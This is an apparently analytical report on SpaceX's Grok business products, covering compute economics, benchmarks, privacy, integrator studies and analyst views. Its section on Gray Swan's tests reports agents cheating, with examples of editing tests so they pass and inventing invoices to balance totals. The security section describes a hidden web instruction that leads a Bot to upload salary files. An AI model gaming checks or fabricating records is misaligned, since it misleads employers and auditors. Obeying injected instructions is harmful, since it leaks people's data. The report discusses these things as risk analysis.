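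The compute contracts give a rough idea of how much Grok has to earn to match the rent from the same processors. Under its June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month for each processor. To replace that money, SpaceX would need about 32 Grok customers at $120 a month, or 128 at $30, and one processor would have to be enough to serve them all. The comparison is inexact because SpaceX has several generations of chips and some may be hard to rent out. But Musk told analysts that customers were renewing their leases at higher prices, which increases the amount Grok would have to earn.

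A business that signs up for a $30 plan has shown that it wants Grok Bot at that price, but it might not pay $90 if that turned out to be what the service costs to provide. A consulting firm in the partner network may therefore spend three months building a client's workflow around a Bot whose price or allowance then changes.

The product could still become profitable if its high costs fall. Meta also faces high costs with its own agent, Muse, and Osmonbekov reports that Meta expects to make its computing ten times more efficient within a year. If SpaceX achieved even half that improvement, many of today's unprofitable customers could become profitable at the same price.

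Musk says SpaceX aims for now to split its computing power evenly between its own products and outside customers. He also thinks Grok Bot "may end up being what uses most of our Super Intelligence compute". If SpaceX turned down high-paying leases to make room for Grok, that would show confidence in the product, but it wouldn't prove that businesses were willing to pay what Grok costs.

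## Independent tests of Grok and surveys of business use

How long customers keep paying for Grok will depend partly on how it compares with its rivals. SpaceX released Grok 4.7, the newest model that partners can deploy, on 21 September 2026. Its successor, Grok 4.8, had no official release date, price or test scores in early December, according to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026). Musk reportedly answered "Not as good" when asked how Grok 4.8 would compare with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

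### Overall scores

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* lists two tests of programming and seven others, which cover long office assignments, tasks in business apps, questions about professional documents, factual knowledge, physics, scientific research and very hard academic questions. A score of 35 on the index doesn't mean that a model got 35% of the tasks right, because the tests use different scales.

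| Model | Date of score | Index score | Cost per task | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 23 November | 65 | $26.54 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 23 November | 62 | $4.00 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 23 November | 61 | $6.44 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 30 October | 59 | $7.76 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 30 October | 58 | $10.04 | 50% |
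| Grok 4.7 | 30 October | 35 | $6.18 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 6 December | 31 | $4.68 | 40% |

The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, and the October scores come from an earlier edition. Most of these models have several effort levels, which control how long they work on a problem, and the table uses each model's best-scoring level. In October, Grok 4.7 seems to have gained nothing from its highest level, where it scored 34 and cost about a fifth more.

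Grok 4.7 is a long way behind, with a score close to the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, the most basic model in Anthropic's 5.5 range. It fell short of Musk's August prediction that it would "exceed all current models", which Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported.

Musk had some reason for optimism at the time. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5. Grok 4.6 now scores 31 because Artificial Analysis has switched to harder tests, not because the model has got worse. The new tests separate models that used to score about the same. Fable 5.1, a slightly later version of Fable 5, scored about 50 on the new index in October.

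A business whose tasks resemble the older, easier tests may therefore notice little difference between Grok and a model with a much higher score. The difference will probably be noticeable to a business whose work is closer to the new tests, which include jobs that take several hours.

Grok also does better at office work than its overall score suggests. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives it 1,657 points on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office assignments, compared with 1,678 for Fable 5.1 and 1,487 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess. By the usual formula, Fable 5.1 would beat Grok 4.7 in about 53% of direct comparisons.

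SpaceX chose which results to put on that page, but it included some in which Grok did worse than another model. Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% on a test of long terminal tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. On a test of legal work, Grok scored highest of the four models shown, with 19.6% to Fable 5.1's 6.7%. Grok's score is still low enough that a law firm would have to check everything it wrote.

### Why cheap tokens can make expensive tasks

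SpaceX advertises Grok 4.7 as "half the price of comparable models", which is fair if one compares token prices. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. SpaceX's page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

Cost per task is the average bill for one of the index's tasks, and Grok isn't cheap by this measure. In October, Grok 4.7 scored 35 at $6.18 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest effort level got the same score for $0.16, about a fortieth as much, and Claude Opus 5.5 on low effort got it for $0.98. A company could have got the same average performance for much less money by using a rival's top model at its cheapest setting.

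This can happen because an agent runs the model many times for one job. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) points out that the agent rereads everything so far on each run. The customer also pays when the agent fails and retries. PitchBook concluded in July that the price per token "says almost nothing about what a task costs". It placed Grok 4.5, then the newest Grok, on the "commodity floor" of the market, among the models with the lowest token prices.

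Rereading accounts for much of the bill in Artificial Analysis' figures for Grok 4.6, which has the same token prices as Grok 4.7. To complete the index, Grok 4.6 read 4.55 billion tokens and wrote 79.9 million, or about 57 read for each one written. The writing cost roughly $480. The reading would have cost $9,100 at full price, or $2,275 if every token had qualified for the 75% discount on recently processed text. Writing therefore made up between 5% and 17% of the bill, so a low price for output tokens saves little for a customer whose agent spends most of its budget on reading.

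Grok has also sometimes been cheaper per task. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Grok 4.5 inside Grok Build and found that it cost $2.49 per task. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $11.80 in Anthropic's own coding tool, because it had higher token prices and used nearly four times as many tokens. Partners deploy a model together with a tool like Grok Build, and a well-designed tool can greatly reduce how much text the model rereads.

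The tasks affect the cost at least as much. The same model, Grok 4.6, cost $0.84 per task on the August index and costs $4.68 on the current one. Answering a customer's email about a late delivery should cost far less than either figure. A partner who wants to quote a client a monthly price has to measure the cost on that client's work.

### How often Grok guesses

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or make something up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures how often models make something up, using 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It calls this share the hallucination rate, but the rest of this section calls it the guessing rate.

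Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* reports that Grok 4.6 answers 46% of the questions correctly and has a guessing rate of about 40%. Out of 100 questions, it gets 46 right. Of the other 54, it answers about 21 incorrectly and gives a partial answer or none to about 33.

The rivals' rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' November report on GPT-6.2 Astra and October report on Gemini 4 Carbon. Grok 4.6 guessed less often than the OpenAI and Anthropic models listed and much more often than Google's. A model with a lower guessing rate can still make more errors. Suppose one model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses on half of the rest, while another knows 40 and guesses on a quarter of the rest. The first gives 10 wrong answers and the second gives 15, even though its guessing rate is half as high.

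Accuracy rose from 35% in Grok 4.3 to 52% in Grok 4.5, but the guessing rate rose from 25% to 54%, so wrong answers per 100 questions went up from about 16 to 26. Artificial Analysis says this is common because larger models contain more knowledge but also answer with more confidence. Grok 4.7 uses a larger base model than Grok 4.6, so it may guess more often.

For many office tasks, a partner can reduce guessing by giving the model the relevant documents and requiring it to cite the passage it used. This helps with questions such as when an order will arrive, but it helps less when the documents don't contain the answer, because a model that tends to guess may still produce one.

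### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

The most worrying result for Grok comes from Gray Swan, a security start-up that tests AI agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) found that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, at 62.8%.

The percentages don't show how Gray Swan distinguished cheating from an honest mistake. In its own tests, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan's standard may be stricter or looser. AISI doesn't prompt models to cheat. It has another AI read the record of each run, including the model's reasoning, and label the violations. Because that monitor can miss some, AISI treats its results as minimum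 estimates.

Two invented examples show what such a definition covers. In the first, a programmer asks an agent to fix a program until it passes its tests, without changing the tests, and the agent edits a test so that it always passes. In the second, an accountant asks an agent to match 400 payments to invoices, and the agent matches 390 and creates ten fake invoices for the rest, which makes the totals agree.

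An ordinary error in the accountant's case would leave the totals wrong, so somebody would probably notice. Cheating is harder to catch because it manipulates what people check. A person watching the agent might see the fake invoices, but Grok Bot is designed to work unattended. By the time an auditor finds the invoices, the Bot may have made hundreds more, and the client will ask why the consulting firm didn't notice.

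People who design tests for cheating normally give the agent an opportunity or a reason to cheat. Most everyday jobs offer neither, so the result doesn't show that Grok cheats on half of all office tasks. The rate may also vary widely between scenarios. A model that always cheated in 13 of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 12 would score 52%, and a business that only had tasks like those 12 would see no cheating. But even a 1% rate would add up to three cases of cheating a day for a Bot that handled 300 jobs a day.

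The comparison between models is harder to dismiss, since Gray Swan reports the other models' results on the same tracker. Grok's rate is more than twelve times Fable 5.2's. A partner can limit the damage by having a separate system check the agent's work and by preventing the agent from changing what that system checks, such as the test files or the list of invoices. These safeguards take engineers' time, which reduces any savings the client gets from choosing Grok.

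SpaceX's own safety claims are about users with bad intentions. SpaceX says Grok 4.7 is its strongest model at refusing dangerous requests and let through only 3.3% of risky prompts on the company's cybersecurity test. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) also reports that an outside firm, LatchBio, found Grok 4.6 the best of the models it tested at refusing disguised biological hazards while still doing routine lab work, which is a real advantage for a biotech company. But the user in the accountant's office is honest, and a model that does very well on these tests can still break an honest employer's rules.

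### Which vendors businesses pay

Surveys and spending records could show whether such results affect what companies buy. Unfortunately, both methods have trouble with Grok.

Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in November 2025 for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on AI models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. All other developers, including xAI, shared the remaining 12%. Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic looks like the market leader. The estimate could still be right, but it would be more convincing if a source without a stake found something similar.

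The survey also took place before xAI introduced its workplace versions of Grok and before SpaceX owned either xAI or Cursor. Its results give a rough picture of the market SpaceX was about to enter, but they don't measure how SpaceX has done since.

Another method is to count how many companies pay each AI vendor by company card. Card records avoid errors from faulty memory or exaggeration. But a card company has data only on its own customers, which may be younger and smaller than the average business. Card records also miss bank transfers, which large corporations often use to pay big software bills.

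Card records are especially hard to interpret for SpaceX. They show the amount and the payee but not which product the employee used. Because the X Subscription is a bundle, the same charge might come from a programmer who uses Cursor or a marketing manager who wants a check mark on X. Grok 4.7 is also available through other companies' cloud platforms, and a business that buys it there may see only the cloud company's name on its bill.

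Cursor also complicates surveys. An engineering manager might pay SpaceX for Cursor while the programmers set it to use Claude. If asked which AI vendor the company pays, the manager could reasonably name Cursor, SpaceX or Anthropic. Adding Cursor's customers to Grok's makes SpaceX look like a major supplier of AI models, but counting only people who name Grok misses the programmers who choose Grok inside Cursor.

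A useful survey would list Cursor, Grok and Grok Bot separately, and record which model people mostly use in Cursor and how much each company spends. It would also have to be recent, because Grok Bot is new, and an employee answering in December might not know that Cursor and Grok Build are now one product.

### Customer data and the security record

Data protection can decide a sale before anyone compares test scores, and it was the main worry of the integrator Kovar interviewed who hadn't yet joined the network. Grok Business and Grok Enterprise come with a promise not to train on customers' data, while Grok Bot only let customers opt out when it launched.

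Somebody has to remember to use an opt-out. An IT department can opt out once for the whole company if it controls the accounts, but not for a sales representative who buys an individual plan and connects it to the company's customer list. A partner should therefore find out which plans a client's employees already have before setting up new ones.

The encryption on a Bot's cloud computer protects the files if somebody steals a disk or copies the stored data. But the Bot has to read the files to work, so encryption doesn't stop it from sending one to the wrong person.

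For that risk, it matters more that all of one person's Bots share a machine. A finance director might have one Bot that prepares the payroll and another that reads suppliers' websites. If a website contained a hidden instruction to find and upload salary files, the second Bot might find the payroll on the shared machine. The director could avoid this by running the two Bots from separate accounts, but would have to pay for a second subscription. Team Bots need extra care because several colleagues share them and they can hold the team's passwords.

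SpaceX's website links to several documents that corporate lawyers will ask for. The data processing addendum is a contract about how a vendor handles personal data. American hospitals and insurers need a business associate agreement before they can let an outside company process patients' records. SpaceX also lists its subprocessors, the other companies that may handle customers' data on its behalf. The list is worth reading for buyers of Grok Bot, because a client that has approved SpaceX as a supplier may not have approved Anthropic, Midjourney or Suno, whose models the Bot is also meant to use.

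Grok's best-known privacy failure came from its "share" button. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. The button was designed to create a public web page for the conversation, which search engines could find. Many users apparently didn't realise this, and some of the conversations included documents they had uploaded. This happened in the consumer product, before Grok Business existed, but an employee who used the button to show a colleague a draft contract could have made it public.

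Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access within about a month. During the block, a company with an office in Kuala Lumpur could have lost a tool its staff relied on because of other people's misuse. A company that uses Grok in several countries should have another model ready to take over.

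### From test scores to a particular deployment

Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan tested models on tasks they had chosen, but a client buys a system that also includes plugins, connectors, permissions and employees. A better model wouldn't have stopped the fictional plumbing distributor's Bot from promising out-of-stock parts if the connector was sending it old stock figures.

It isn't certain which model a Grok Bot customer gets. If the Bot gives a difficult job to Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7's scores don't apply to that job. Musk has reportedly also said that most requests to the Bot are simple and that a fast version of Grok 4.8 would answer them. Grok 4.7's cheating rate of 50.9% could therefore be much too high or too low for the Bot as a whole. A partner can ask SpaceX which model handles which jobs, and whether the customer can keep the Bot to one model.

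Surveys of business use are even less useful than tests for judging whether Grok suits a particular organization. If a survey found that 5% of companies paid for Grok, a hospital still wouldn't know whether Grok could write its discharge letters.

The best evidence for a client is a trial on its own work. The distributor could take 200 old emails for which it knows the right answer and run them through Grok and one rival, using the same connectors. It could count the correct answers, the confident wrong ones and the cost of each reply. If Grok answered 180 correctly and the rival 186, the difference could easily be luck, and the distributor might reasonably choose on price or convenience. If Grok answered only 140 correctly, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck.

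Even a careful trial would probably miss rare problems. If a Bot cheats on one email in 500, there is about a two-in-three chance that it won't cheat on any of 200 emails. The distributor would have to keep checking a sample of the Bot's work after the engineers had left, and repeat the trial whenever SpaceX changed the model.

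## Studies of whether outside help makes business AI pay

The plumbing distributor can test Grok on old emails to see whether it answers them well, but the test won't show whether the consulting firm was worth its $192,000. SpaceX's network is based on the assumption that businesses get more from AI with outside specialists. A 2025 report by NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, seems to support this. It found that business AI projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for internal projects.

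### The MIT NANDA report

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Its comparison of outside and internal projects is based on the interviews, in which people reported their own results and used varying definitions of success.

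The figures are also hard to reconcile. The text presents 67% and 33% as success rates, but a table shortly afterwards gives nearly the same numbers as shares of all deployments. Suppose companies tried 30 projects with partners and 60 without, and deployed 20 of the partnered projects and 10 of the internal ones. Internal projects would make up 33% of deployments, but only 17% of them would have succeeded. Challapally and colleagues saw far more internal projects than partnered ones but had no precise count of either, which they would need to calculate success rates.

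They also found that 20% of organisations had piloted custom or task-specific AI tools and 5% had got one into production. That is a quarter of those that ran pilots, yet if partnered pilots succeeded 67% of the time and internal ones 33%, the overall rate should be between those two figures. Perhaps "deployment" had a looser meaning in the interviews than in the 5% figure, which counts only tools that users or executives credited with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

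The report's famous claim that 95% of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI probably also comes from that 5%. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) quoted Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who read the document several times and found no further support for the 95%. Werbach pointed out that a tool could miss this standard and still bring some return, and BigDATAwire made a similar objection. Raynovich also noted that NANDA develops technology for AI agents, which its report promotes. His counterevidence is a database of more than 130 company case studies, which he admits leans towards successes.

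Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) added to the confusion by giving the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, neither of which matches the original report.

The biggest problem with applying the comparison to SpaceX's network is that NANDA defined a partnership as buying a tool from a vendor or developing one with the vendor. A distributor that subscribed to Grok Bot and set it up alone would count as having an outside partner. At best, the comparison is a reason to buy Grok rather than build something similar. It doesn't show that a customer should also hire a Transformation Partner.

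The interviews suggest that partners help vendors sell. When executives explained how they discovered AI tools, existing vendor partnerships accounted for 20%, new integrations or partner referrals for 15%, and informal recommendations from peers for 13%. But some of the largest savings came from ending contracts with outside firms, including $2 million to $10 million a year saved on outsourced customer service and document processing.

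### Why a raw comparison misleads

Even with perfect counts, the NANDA comparison wouldn't show that partners caused the difference, because companies choose whether to seek outside help, and the reasons for their choice may also affect whether they succeed. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged this problem, known as selection, noting that companies that choose partners may differ in technical staff, buying skills and appetite for risk.

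A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose well-prepared companies, with tidy records and a boss who follows the project, succeed 60% of the time alone and 70% with an integrator. Badly prepared companies succeed 20% of the time alone and 30% with an integrator. The integrator adds ten percentage points in both groups. A study then compares 100 companies that hired an integrator with 100 that didn't.

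| Who tends to hire | Success with an integrator | Success without one | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly prepared companies (80 of the 100 that hire, 20 of the 100 that don't) | 62% | 28% | +34 points |
| Mostly unprepared companies (20 of the 100 that hire have prepared, 80 of the 100 that don't) | 38% | 52% | −14 points |

The true effect of integrators is the same in both rows, but they seem to more than double the success rate when mostly prepared companies hire them and seem to cause harm when mostly struggling companies do.

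Either pattern could apply to Grok. A company that can afford Bain probably has a decent IT department, while another might call in an integrator because its first attempt failed. Comparing equally prepared companies would give the right answer, but outsiders can't easily see how well a company has prepared.

### What successful projects have in common

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examines 51 AI deployments in 41 organisations. It covers only successful projects, so it can't show whether outside help improves the odds of success. Even if 60% of these projects had used an integrator, for example, the same share of failed projects might have used one too.

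Their interviews are more useful for learning what a good integrator would have to do. In 77% of cases, the hardest problem was managing change, fixing data or redesigning the work, rather than the technology. 61% of the successful projects followed at least one failure.

A logistics company that received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year, some by fax or phone, apparently had help from a technology services firm. An executive at that firm described finding 750 invoice templates that nobody had ever reviewed, most of them repetitive. The new AI system took eight weeks to reach production and cut the staff needed from seven to two. But the logistics company's president also checked progress every week, and its own experts corrected thousands of the AI's outputs. It's impossible to tell how the project would have gone without the outside firm.

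In contrast, a retailer in the same collection cancelled its contract with a specialised vendor. It had built a custom system on the vendor's product, then found that it could rebuild the system with Claude.

BCG reported in 2025 that organisations combining their own staff with outside vendors were more satisfied than those relying on either alone. That fits the logistics case, but BCG sells outside help, and satisfaction doesn't show that the organisations made money.

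### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Programming is easier to study because the software records nearly every step. It's also the work that Bain and Tech Mahindra stress in their statements about SpaceX. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with no spending limits.

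Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Early adopters of AI had been far more productive than their coworkers before they adopted it, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record. They also used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to subtract changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

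Even that is uncertain, because two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but people were also checking less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers can reverse a mistake only after someone notices it, so the flat reversal rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out problems that build up slowly.

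Developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output three months after starting with AI, and about twice their earlier output after nine months. The distributor's consultants leave after twelve weeks, so if the distributor compared its programmers' output before the project with their output nine months later, it would credit the consultants with improvement that might have come with practice anyway.

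Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. This weakens the case for hiring partners to modernise old systems, though replacing an old system differs from adding features to it. One financial technology company in Pereira and colleagues' collection used a coding agent to move millions of lines of old code in weeks.

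He and colleagues couldn't measure the value of outside training because the training was the same for everyone at a company, so they had no differences to compare. Measuring its value would require a study of many companies.

### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that was also using AI undetected. With all the tools together, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

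Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the drop. The figure for commits includes agents that work alone, while the figure for releases doesn't, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

Selection could also have inflated these results, since programmers may pick up a new tool just as they get busy. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. These developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run. Coding agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of that increase.

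The researchers attribute the gap between code and releases to the people who review, combine and release the code. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two can't replace each other at all. If human effort stays fixed and AI multiplies the amount of code by *A*, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

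[θ*A*⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage rise in that stage's output from a 1% rise in code, starting from the level before AI. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people can't review and release it all.

An integrator that only teaches programmers to write code faster would soon run into this limit. Helping a client review and test the code could add much more, so Exadel was probably right to focus on how a company should review what agents write. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports similar advice from Demirer, who suggests smaller teams and more resources for the last stages of development.

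Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared across four software marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps didn't increase. Their data didn't cover software that companies build for internal use. An insurer's staff have to use its new claims system, for example, so the finding may not apply to that kind of software.

### Practice or better models

The coding studies differ on why the gains grow, and the reason matters to partners. A study by He and colleagues linked the growth to how much each developer had used AI, but it couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a fake model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

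Demirer and colleagues lean towards better models as the explanation for the growing gain. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of an autocomplete tool whose model hadn't changed showed no such growth.

Training and forward-deployed engineers could help a client improve sooner if practice matters most. If the model matters most, the choice of vendor becomes more important, and Grok 4.7's low test scores might outweigh what a good partner could add. Both probably matter, but neither study shows how much a Grok customer should expect from each.

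### How far the findings apply to Grok

None of these studies covers Grok. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because Cursor has since become Grok Build, but their records don't show which model each developer used. The company in that study dropped Cursor in February 2026, after Claude Code had become the dominant tool there. Demirer and colleagues left Cursor's agents out of their analysis.

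Problems with people and processes, such as messy invoices and overworked code reviewers, should slow down a Grok project as much as any other. The percentages are a poor guide to how a Grok project would turn out, since they depend on the tool, the model and the company. Pereira and colleagues found that companies could freely swap one AI model for another in 42% of the cases they studied, so the model mattered at least somewhat in most of the rest.

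The coding results are even weaker evidence about Grok Bot's office work, because an email from a Bot may reach a customer without the automatic tests or any of the review that a pull request usually goes through.

SpaceX could test the value of its partners fairly cheaply. If more customers want accredited engineers than the partners can supply, SpaceX could use a lottery to decide who gets them in January and who waits until April. The waiting customers would use Grok on their own. The lottery would remove the selection problem because, on average, both groups would start out equally well prepared. If both were getting equally good results from Grok at the end of March, the engineers' fees would be hard to justify.

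## What analysts and reporters say about SpaceX's commitment to business customers

The plumbing distributor's project pays off only if Grok keeps working and improving long after the engineers have left. Several analysts doubt that SpaceX will keep selling business software that long. Its founder's main ambitions are elsewhere, most of its AI revenue comes from rent, and in November it broke up the team behind one of its own Grok products.

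### Forrester's four gaps

Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, published *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX's Grok And Cursor?* in mid-2026, before SpaceX launched Grok Bot or opened the partner network. The firm thought SpaceX had impressive assets, especially its own data centers, but might not want corporate customers. If SpaceX did want them, Forrester thought it would need four things it lacked: a vision of how a company runs on AI, a platform for building and running agents, a sales and partner organisation, and customers' trust that it would stay in the market.

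Forrester's example of a vision was "From Hierarchy to Intelligence", in which Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha imagine agents replacing a company's layer of managers. The network offers no comparable vision. Bain's description of AI-led software development comes closest, but it covers only one department and is Bain's own. This gap probably matters least. The distributor wants its emails answered, and it would be unlikely to reject a Bot that does this just because the seller has no theory of management. A chief executive choosing one vendor for the whole company might care more.

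Forrester says an agent platform needs builder tools, which let a company design an agent, and a "runtime", which keeps many agents working by coordinating them, supplying their data and tools, enforcing rules and recording what they do. Forrester thought that xAI brought little beyond the model and some builder tools, and that Cursor strengthened only the builder tools, mainly for programming.

SpaceX has since worked on this gap itself. Forkast presents Grok Bot as a push to bring entire enterprise teams, not just programmers, into work that agents manage. Each Bot's cloud computer provides part of a runtime, and Marketplace Partners can add connections to other software. Oversight is harder to provide. If an insurer runs 300 Bots and one emails a customer the wrong file, somebody has to find out which Bot did it, what it had read, and whether others are making the same mistake. A Transformation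 Partner could build that oversight for one client, but if every partner has to build its own, customers will keep paying for the same work. The network therefore mostly helps customers work around the gap instead of closing it.

The network addresses SpaceX's sales gap. Forrester wrote that large deals require account teams, solution engineers and channel partners, and that SpaceX's realistic option was to "borrow a sales force" through systems integrators and enterprise vendors. SpaceX has done almost exactly that, though it may have gotten the idea from Cursor.

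Forrester considered Cursor's customers the most valuable part of that purchase, but only "a foot in the door". Programmers can often start using a code editor without asking anyone above their manager, but an agent that reads payroll data needs approval from much more senior people. Firms like Bain and NTT Data have contacts at that level, though SpaceX's rivals use those contacts too.

The network does less to close the trust gap than any other. Companies that sign multiyear contracts want stable product plans, durable support and no risk that the vendor will abandon the product. Forrester called this a hard sell for a company whose founder "would rather colonize Mars". It thought the $60 billion purchase of Cursor showed that SpaceX was serious, but also attached a fast-growing company to an AI lab that had lost all 11 of Musk's co-founders. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that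 more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had also left since the February merger, some by choice and some not.

SpaceX's announcement of the network does not promise, for example, three years of support for each product or a year's notice before closing one. The network may still help a little, because a customer with an abandoned product would have an integrator who could move the work to another vendor.

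Other research firms raised different concerns about trust, focusing on SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor. Gartner's *SpaceX’s Cursor Acquisition Gives Its Enterprise AI Ambitions a Launch Vehicle* (2026) welcomed the money and computing power Cursor would gain, but warned software leaders about who would control Cursor's plans and whether customers would keep their choice of models, which they have so far. HFS Research's *SpaceX takes market money and buys Cursor* told technology chiefs more bluntly that Musk would learn what they code and how, and that they should read Cursor's terms closely.

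Forrester advised watching SpaceX "as a signal, not a supplier" unless it built the sales force, services and runtime that business agents require. SpaceX has since made some progress on all three, so the advice is partly out of date. Forrester's article ends by offering clients a session with the analyst. A firm that sells such sessions benefits when choosing a vendor looks difficult, though that gives it no obvious reason to be harder on SpaceX than on other vendors. Its list of requirements is most useful as a set of questions for SpaceX, and the answers can change within a few months.

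### The November cuts

Trust became a more pressing question on 23 November, when The New York Times reported that SpaceX had disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and moved engineers to the main Grok model. Musk had told engineers that revenue per GPU (the chip used to train and run AI models) mattered, "not benchmarks". *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk also warned engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

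The reports disagree about what happened to the team. The Times reported that its members moved to the main model. About ten days earlier, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* said that SpaceX had laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team. Layoffs would have saved SpaceX their salaries, while moving them would have given the main model experienced people. Both accounts could be partly right, with some engineers leaving and others changing jobs.

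钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* also says SpaceX cut about 60 employees from the Grok Imagine video team, and adds that a few remain to keep the product running. It relays other reports, so its figure isn't independent confirmation.

Much of this reporting relies on unnamed insiders. They can reliably say whether a team still exists, but they are less reliable about why it ended, because few of them would have been present when Musk made the decision and those who just lost their jobs may suspect the worst. The end of the Grok Imagine team is therefore well supported, but any claim that SpaceX is giving up on Grok would be a guess.

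### Renting chips or improving Grok

Musk's remark about revenue reflects a conflict over how SpaceX uses its chips. SpaceX can train the next Grok on a chip, run the current Grok on it for customers, or rent it to a company that competes with Grok. Training is the only use that doesn't bring in money right away.

If SpaceX spent three months training a model on 100,000 processors, it would give up about $1.16 billion in rent, based on the roughly $3,850 a month that Anthropic paid per processor under its June terms. That is probably more than Grok and X subscriptions together earned in the third quarter. The new model would have to bring in a lot of business to justify the training run, and it might turn out no better than its rivals.

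A manager who had to maximise revenue per GPU this quarter would cut training first. Grok would then fall further behind and earn less from each chip, which would make renting chips out even more attractive. The rented chips would also help Anthropic serve the companies that SpaceX's partners are trying to win.

Grok's position gives SpaceX some reason to prefer renting out its computing capacity. Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, cites a May ranking by web visits that put Grok fifth among seven major assistants, with a falling share. The ranking mostly measures the public's habits and predates Grok Bot. SpaceX's managers have also claimed that new spending on computing pays for itself in less than a year, which very few business software projects could be expected to do.

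Renting also has a weakness, as Webull points out. AI developers such as Anthropic keep the models and the customers, while SpaceX pays for chips and buildings that lose value and that it may struggle to rent out once the shortage ends. SpaceX therefore needs another use for the chips, and Grok is the obvious one. Everest Group went further and argued that without compelling software such as Cursor, SpaceX's data centers were "infrastructure without a business model". SpaceX has since signed leases that disprove this while chips are scarce, but it could become true again if rents fall.

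Some coverage overstates the rental business's dominance. Udinmwen's article attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to rent from Anthropic and Google, but that is the share of the entire Super Intelligence segment. Even if all of the segment's revenue except advertising had been rent, rent would have been about 48% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

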